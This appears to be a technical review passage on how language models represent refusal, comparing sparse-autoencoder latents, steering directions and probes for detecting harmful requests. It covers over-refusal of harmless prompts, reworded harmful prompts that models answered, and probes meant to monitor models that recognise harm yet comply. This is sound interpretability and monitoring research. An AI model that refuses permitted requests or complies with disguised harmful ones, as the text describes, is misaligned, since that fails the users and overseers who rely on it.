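*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. The evaluations cover first letters, professions, sentiment, languages, code and news topics, but not refusal, so whether a Matryoshka SAE has a cleaner latent for harmful requests is still an open question.

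### The case for narrow latents

A narrow latent can be more informative than a broad direction. Chanin and colleagues do not regard splitting as a fault in itself, since separate latents for capital and lowercase L may be more useful than one for both, depending on the task. Similarly, a refusal direction shows that the model is likely to refuse, but not why. If latent 20384 fires and latent 70149 does not, the likely trigger is a stereotype rather than a request for dangerous instructions.

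Latents for specific harms would be especially useful for diagnosing over-refusal. When a model refuses a question about strangle options, a trading strategy, the refusal direction is strongly active, as it is for a real threat. If a latent for physical violence also fires on the word "strangle", that would suggest the model mistook the finance term for violence.

The argument works for splitting, where a researcher can find the narrow latents and say what each one covers, but not for absorption, where the gaps in an absorbed latent are arbitrary and its label doesn't indicate them. Even with a clean split, the researcher needs most of the narrow latents, because each one identifies only one reason for refusing.

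### What a silent latent shows

When a latent is inactive on a prompt, the SAE reconstructs the activation without that latent's decoder vector. Setting the latent to zero would change nothing, so the model's behavior on the prompt does not depend on that latent's contribution. The decoder vector's direction may still be present in the activation, supplied by other latents or the error term.

When a latent doesn't fire on a prompt, the strength of the evidence that the model doesn't represent the prompt as harmful depends on how often the latent fires when it should. Suppose that the model represents half of a set of prompts as harmful, and that a latent fires on 90% of those and 2% of the rest. If the latent doesn't fire on a prompt, the chance that the model represents the prompt as harmful falls from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose that another latent has absorbed most weapons requests, so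 that the first latent fires on only 10% of the weapons prompts it should. If the first latent doesn't fire on a weapons prompt, the chance falls only to 48%, so its failure to fire is almost no evidence. If it does fire, the chance rises to 83%, so its firing is still informative.

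## Reading several latents together

If an SAE spreads a concept over several latents, a group of them may represent it better than any single one. Yeo and colleagues looked for a small set of latents that accounts for refusals of harmful requests, then divided it into harm latents and refusal latents. Joad and colleagues compared the latents active in eleven kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to harm, such as declining to transcribe an audio file.

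### Selecting a group by direction and effect

Yeo and colleagues studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama SAEs alone have about a million latents across 32 layers. They narrowed the latents down in two steps.

1. In each layer, they took the ten latents whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine with the refusal direction. In Llama, this left 320 candidates.
2. They estimated how much each candidate affects the first word of the reply, averaged the estimates over the prompt's tokens, and kept the top 20.

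The second step uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all latents from gradients instead of changing them one at a time. It compares a run in which the model refuses, usually starting with "I", with a contrasting run in which it starts with another word. Let $m$ be the probability of the other word minus the probability of "I". The score of latent $j$ on a token is approximately

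$$\text{IE}_j \approx \left(z_j^{\text{contrast}} - z_j^{\text{refusal}}\right) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}},$$

where the bar is an average over ten points between the two runs.

For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 6 in the refusal and 1 in the contrasting run, and the average gradient is $-0.04$. Its score is $-5 \times -0.04 = 0.2$. With a gradient of $-0.001$, the same latent would score only 0.005. A latent that is inactive in both runs scores 0 whatever its gradient, so the score excludes such latents, which a search by cosine alone can select.

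Neither step was reliable alone. Without the cosine filter, attribution selected Gemma latents for creativity and programming syntax, probably because it is based on only the first word of the reply. The cosine filter alone worked well in Llama but poorly in Gemma, where it seems to have favoured latents near the layer that the refusal direction came from.

To test whether the selected latents can cause refusal, Yeo and colleagues set them to fixed positive values on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. Both models began to refuse. In Gemma, latents the team selected by cosine alone were much worse at causing refusal.

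They also tried ranking latents by activation difference. Taking each latent's highest value in a prompt worked much better than averaging its values over the tokens, but intervening on the resulting latents still had large side effects. It reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 62.2% to 23.2%, while intervening on the latents from the two-step method reduced it to 60.1%.

The researchers selected the latents on the same prompts they used in the main tests, so the results show how well the latents explain refusals on those prompts but not on others. The cosine filter also excludes any latent that influences refusal along a very different direction, as some vectors in a concept cone would.

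When Yeo and colleagues trained several of the base-model Gemma SAEs further on conversations, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed refusal direction and the original rose from 0.86 to 0.98. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' earlier finding that chat data matters for representing refusal.

### Latents shared by seven kinds of harm

To distinguish harm latents from refusal latents, Yeo and colleagues used CatQA, which sorts harmful questions into 11 categories. They kept the seven categories in which the models refused more than 80% of requests and selected 20 latents for each. Seven latents appeared in all seven sets in Gemma, and ten did in Llama. This leaves 13 category-specific latents per category in Gemma and ten in Llama.

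The researchers call the common latents refusal latents and the category-specific ones harm latents. Their main evidence is that refusal depended more on the common latents than on the specific ones, even within the specific ones' own category. The common latents were also most active on the template tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by refusal. Harm latents often matched the words they fired on. One labeled "risky behavior", for instance, fired on "overdosing".

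However, a latent for general harmfulness would also appear in all seven sets, since every prompt in the study was harmful. A strong effect on refusal doesn't rule this out, because steering along a harmfulness direction can also cause refusals. Testing the common latents on harmless prompts that the model refuses would help show whether they represent refusal or harmfulness.

The category-specific group is mixed too, because some of its latents appeared in several categories and had broad labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". Yeo and colleagues suggest, only as an idea for future work, that a model might recognise harm, then consider legality, then consequences, and then refuse.

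Both groups had low cosines with the refusal direction, averaging 0.23 for the refusal latents and 0.19 for the harm latents.

### From harm latents to refusal latents

Yeo and colleagues then asked whether harm latents help to activate refusal latents. They suppressed the harm latents and measured the refusal latents at the template tokens after the request. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal latents' activation that disappears:

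$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

For example, if the refusal latents' activation falls from 40 to 20.8, the rate is 0.48. For comparison, the team suppressed random sets with 100 times as many latents.

| Model | Suppression rate: harm latents | Suppression rate: random latents | Fall in probability of "I": harm latents | Fall in probability of "I": random latents |
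|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The results support a path inside the model from recognising harm to refusing. About half of the refusal latents' activation depended on the harm latents, which fits the evidence that recognition and refusal are separate steps.

The random sets are a weaker control than their size suggests, because the intervention does nothing to inactive latents. Llama Scope SAEs are so sparse that only one or two of 1,000 random latents would be active on a typical token, but the team chose the harm latents partly because they were active on harmful prompts.

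The harm latents also point partly towards refusal, because both groups had to pass the cosine filter. If 13 perpendicular decoder vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.19 with the refusal direction, their sum has a cosine of $0.19 \times \sqrt{13} \approx 0.69$ with it. Suppressing the harm latents together could therefore reduce activation along the refusal direction, and also reduce any later latent that depends on it. The actual harm latents lie in several layers and overlap, so 0.69 is only an illustration. A better control would use active latents with similar cosines but labels unrelated to harm.

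### Eleven kinds of refusal

Yeo and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues also studied refusals made for other reasons, mainly in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and in a Llama 3 model. Their categories fall into two groups.

- Seven concern harm or policy: a general safety set, a second set of requests with safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and a set from XSTest labelled as over-refusal.
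- Four concern requests that the model cannot properly fulfil: incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks that the model does not support, and questions that treat it as a person.

For each kind, the team took 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones and computed the difference in means at a template token just before the reply. They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the resulting directions as typical. In Gemma, 18 of the 55 pairs are in that range, 26 are above it and 11 are below, with a median of 0.57. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, while those for XSTest and incomplete requests are almost perpendicular, at $-0.06$.

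Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because when the researchers drew new prompts from the same category, the directions had average cosines of at least 0.95. The directions also group more by kind of refusal than by dataset. For example, the safety requests from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, group with harmful requests from other collections rather than with CoCoNot's incomplete requests.

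The topics of the prompts could still contribute, so Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt that should be declined. Each category covered many topics, and the most common topic, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of all prompts.

They then had prompts rewritten to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, recomputed the directions and steered Gemma with them. On 50 harmful requests, steering with directions from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its own limitations from 6 to 26. Three rewritings towards safety had smaller effects, and two others had none. These comparisons were with the unsteered model, so they don't separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of steering in general.

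### Similar refusals, different reasons

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four pools. They used the WildGuard classifier to label each reply as a refusal or not. On XSTest replies, its labels matched the human consensus 96.3% of the time, compared with 90% for a search for typical refusal phrases. The table gives Gemma's refusal rates for five of the directions. Each direction was scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the steering strength.

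| Direction | Harmful refused, strength 60 | Harmless refused, strength 60 | Harmful refused, strength 100 | Harmless refused, strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incomplete requests | 94% | 47% | 98% | 88% |
| unsupported tasks | 95% | 69% | 99% | 96% |
| model treated as a person | 100% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| general safety | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

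At strength 100, every direction makes Gemma refuse nearly everything, but at strength 60 their effects differ much more. From results like those at strength 100, the researchers conclude that steering works like a single control for refusal, whichever direction they use. A later version of the paper acknowledges the differences at strength 60 and describes the near-identical behaviour as the limit at high strength.

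The unsteered model's refusal rates are also uncertain. By design, it should refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, but in one set of Llama results it refuses 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. In Gemma, the weakest steering along any direction gives refusal rates of 20% to 29% on harmless prompts. If the unsteered rate were 50%, even adding a refusal direction would have reduced over-refusal. More likely, the model's responses in these runs differed from the ones the team used to sort the prompts. The results are therefore better for comparing directions with each other than with the unsteered model.

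The directions differ most clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When the model is steered along the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replies that it doesn't understand and needs more context. When it is steered along the direction for unsupported tasks, it explains that it has no body. The team tested each direction on 25 harmful requests. All of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations with the directions for unsupported tasks and for being treated as a person, and all cited safety or ethics with the directions for general safety, inappropriate topics and professional advice.

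The effect on style was weaker in Llama, where the direction for being treated as a person still led most often to safety refusals (48%). In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests usually produced no refusal.

### Ten latents for each kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues ranked latents by separation score to find the ones behind these directions. They then averaged the decoder vectors of the top ten latents for each kind and steered with the average. Steering with random groups of ten latents had much weaker and less regular effects, so ranking by separation score does find latents that can influence refusal.

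At the highest strength, these averages made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. Measured as the share of prompts the model correctly refuses or answers, accuracy at the best setting was 64% with latents and 87% with the original directions. These figures don't fully support the researchers' description of the trade-off as essentially the same for both. The uncertain starting point may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

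The Llama results are harder to interpret. At the highest strength, ten of the eleven latent groups made the model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. With the group for help with crimes, it refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. For incomplete requests, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 77% as strength increased, although the paper describes refusals as rising steadily with strength. High strengths may have disrupted the model's replies.

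A mismatch between the model and the SAE could also be responsible. The SAE was trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version of the paper gives that as the steered model, but tables in the later version list Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the team steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it used latents learned from a different model's activations.

The Gemma latents closely reproduce the refusal directions. For each prompt, the researchers added the decoder vectors of the top latents, weighted by their activations, and compared the sum with the direction for that kind of refusal. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 for the CoCoNot safety requests to 0.97 for questions that treat the model as a person.

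These high cosines limit how similar the groups can be. The directions for being treated as a person and for the XSTest prompts are about 76° apart. Each reconstruction has a cosine of about 0.97 with its own direction, which puts it about 14° away, so the two reconstructions must be at least 48° apart. Either their shared latents have quite different activations, or the latents they don't share contribute much of the difference. Joad and colleagues favour a combination, with a core of common latents and a long tail of latents for particular subjects and styles.

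### How large the shared core is

To measure the core, Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 of an SAE's 16,384 latents for each of the eleven kinds of refusal. In the later version of the paper, 878 latents appear in all eleven lists at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. An earlier version reported 591, 517 and 421 for these layers and concluded that the core shrinks with depth, but the newer figures don't show that trend.

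Neither set of figures shows that hundreds of latents represent refusal, because a list of 1,000 may include many that are unrelated to it. Suppose 32 refused prompts activate 500 different latents at the chosen token. Then at most 500 latents can have a higher firing rate on refused prompts, so at least half of the list must have a firing-rate difference of zero or less. Many of those latents never fire on either set of prompts. If the program breaks ties by latent number, it will put the same silent latents in every list.

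The overlaps look consistent with this. The researchers also compared lists of 3,000 latents from the three layers combined. The lists for being treated as a person and for XSTest share 2,823 latents, and their directions have a cosine of 0.24. The lists for CoCoNot safety requests and help with crimes share fewer latents, 2,368, even though their directions are much more similar, with a cosine of 0.89. If the overlap reflected the latents that form the directions, we would expect the second pair to share more. A better test would count only latents with a clearly positive difference, on prompts not used for ranking.

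The content of the top ten latents is more convincing evidence of a core and a tail. To label them, the team showed GPT-4 the 20 prompts that activated each latent most strongly. Some latents ranked highly in several categories and had labels related to harmful content, prohibited content or disinformation. Others appeared for only one kind of refusal, such as latent 481 for requests for visual art and latent 11313 for requests for help with crime.

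GPT-4's labels also changed with the prompts it saw. It labelled latent 7137 as responding to requests with missing input when it saw examples from all datasets, to malware and doxxing when it saw only crime prompts, and to transcribing media when it saw only unsupported tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the latent responds to several concepts, but the procedure would produce the same pattern for a general refusal latent. If all 20 examples come from crime prompts, GPT-4 will probably describe a kind of crime, whatever the latent represents.

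### Whether these are refusal latents

The ranking compares harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it complied with, so it can't separate refusal from harmfulness. For the four kinds of request that the model can't properly fulfil, the ranking also can't separate refusal from the type of request. A latent for visual art, for example, may represent the subject of the prompt rather than refusal.

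In an appendix, Joad and colleagues computed differences in means between several of the four pools for Gemma and compared the resulting directions with reference directions from a large set of prompts.

| Difference in means | Cosine with harmful-refused minus benign-complied | Cosine with harmful-refused minus harmful-complied |
|---|---|---|
| harmful-refused minus benign-complied | 0.92 | 0.47 |
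| benign-refused minus benign-complied | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The most important figure is the cosine of 0.10 between the usual harmful-refused direction and the benign-refused direction. Both pools in the lower row contain harmless prompts, so the benign-refused direction should reflect refusal. If the usual direction mainly reflected refusal too, the two would be similar. Noise cannot account for such a large difference, because repeated estimates of the benign-refused direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other. The researchers conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a general refusal direction.

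The right column gives a better comparison for harmful requests, because both pools in its reference direction contain harmful prompts. That direction has a cosine of 0.47 with the usual one, so the usual contrast contains something related to refusal. But its cosine with the benign-refused direction is only 0.28. So the difference between Gemma's activations when it refuses a harmful request and when it refuses a harmless one is more than a single harm component. The three cosines correspond to angles of about 84°, 74° and 62°, and three directions in one plane can't have those angles between them.

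This result appears to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding about the last template token. However, the studies used different models and prompts, and Zhao and colleagues measured closeness to averages of whole activations. For Gemma, at least, researchers can't assume that a latent is a refusal latent just because they read it at a particular token.

The XSTest category, named over-refusal, may not offer another test, because the main text and an appendix describe it differently. The main text says it contrasts alarming but harmless prompts with ordinary ones, while the appendix says the refused side consists of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. If the appendix is right, that would explain why this direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for help with crimes, and none of the eleven directions would represent over-refusal.

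The paper's results on removing refusal are also hard to use, because one of its two versions describes the Gemma figures as eleven directions tested on one set of prompts, and the other describes the same figures as one direction tested on eleven sets.

### Redundancy among latents

Joad and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that some refusal latents become active only when others are suppressed. This redundancy affects how to interpret ablation tests.

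Suppose a model refuses if either of two latents is active, and both fire on a harmful request. Ablating one leaves the other active, so the model still refuses, and each latent looks unnecessary when tested alone. A weak effect from ablating one latent therefore doesn't show that the latent plays no part in refusal. Testing latents in groups reveals more, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Twenty latents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

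The more a latent overlaps with those already in use, the less it adds to detection. If two latents each fire on 80% of harmful prompts, the second adds nothing when both fire on the same prompts, but at least one fires on 96% when they fire independently. False alarms also accumulate. If ten latents each fire independently on 1% of harmless prompts, a rule that flags a prompt whenever any of them fires would flag about 10% of harmless prompts. A trained probe can reduce these false alarms by giving each latent its own weight.

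### One latent, several latents or a dense probe

A detector of harmful requests can use one latent, a weighted group of latents, or a probe on the whole activation (a dense probe). A single latent is the easiest to interpret but the most affected by splitting and absorption. A group can cover several kinds of harm. A dense probe can also use information that the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error.

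Yeo and colleagues compared a dense probe with a probe that used only their common refusal latents, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama. They trained both on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. They tested both on new harmful prompts of the same kind and harmful prompts reworded to look innocent, keeping only those that the model had answered.

The researchers wanted to know whether a probe follows the model's refusal. The model had not refused the reworded prompts, so they counted "harmless" as the correct answer for those prompts. The last column below, calculated from the one before it, gives the share that each probe classified as harmful.

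| Model | Probe | Plain prompts classified as harmful | Reworded prompts classified as harmless | Reworded prompts classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | dense | 85% | 52% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | refusal latents | 88% | 85% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | dense | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refusal latents | 83% | 66% | 34% |

The refusal latents predicted refusal on the reworded prompts much better than the dense Llama probe did. But all of those prompts are harmful, and the probe identified 97% of them as harmful, while the latents identified only 34%.

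The dense probe's 97% doesn't show that it detects harm well. As the researchers describe the test, it contained no harmless prompts, so a probe that classified everything as harmful would score 100%. A random baseline in Llama scored 99% on both kinds of prompt. The two probes also differed in more than sparsity, since the team chose the latents for their relation to refusal, while the dense probe learned only from harmfulness labels. A dense probe trained to predict refusal would be a fairer comparison.

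In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got the opposite result on unfamiliar prompts, where SAEs did worse than linear probes. The two results are compatible because Smith's team measured how well each method detects harmful intent, whether or not the model refuses.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal. In the training data, harmful prompts have activation $(1, 1)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$, so a probe can separate them equally well using either number. If the model recognises a harmful prompt but still answers it, the activation is $(1, 0)$. A probe that uses the first number will classify this prompt as harmful, while one that uses the second will classify it as harmless.

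Even when both detectors aim to find harm, their results can differ depending on what is new in the test data. Suppose an SAE represents harmful requests with a separate latent for each topic, and the training data cover ten topics. A probe on those ten latents gives no weight to an eleventh that never fired during training, so it gives a harmful request on the eleventh topic a score of 0, the same as a harmless request.

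A dense probe can use what the topics have in common. Suppose each harmful activation is the sum of one unit of a general harm direction and one unit of its topic's direction, all these directions are perpendicular, and harmless activations are zero. With ten equally common training topics, the difference in means has a weight of 1 on the harm direction and 0.1 on each training topic's direction. A request on a familiar topic then scores 1.1, and one on the new topic scores 1. This shared harm direction is one possible reason for DeepMind's result, and the information lost in reconstruction is another.

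A dense probe is more likely than a latent probe to fail when a misleading cue from the training data changes. If every harmful training prompt ends in a full stop and no harmless one does, a dense probe may give harm and punctuation equal weight. It will then give the same score to a harmful request without a full stop and a harmless request with one. Latents chosen for their effect on refusal are less likely to respond to punctuation. The latent probe also has only ten weights to learn, compared with 4,096 for a dense Llama probe, so it is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

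*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader comparison of probes, suggests that this advantage is not reliable. It tested SAE probes when training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data. The SAE probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

If the only goal is to detect harmful requests, a dense probe is therefore the better default. Refusal latents are more useful alongside the probe. If a well-tested probe classifies a request as harmful and the refusal latents stay inactive, the model may have recognised the harm and still be about to answer. Someone monitoring the model could check those requests first, as long as tests on all four pools have shown that the latents respond to refusal.
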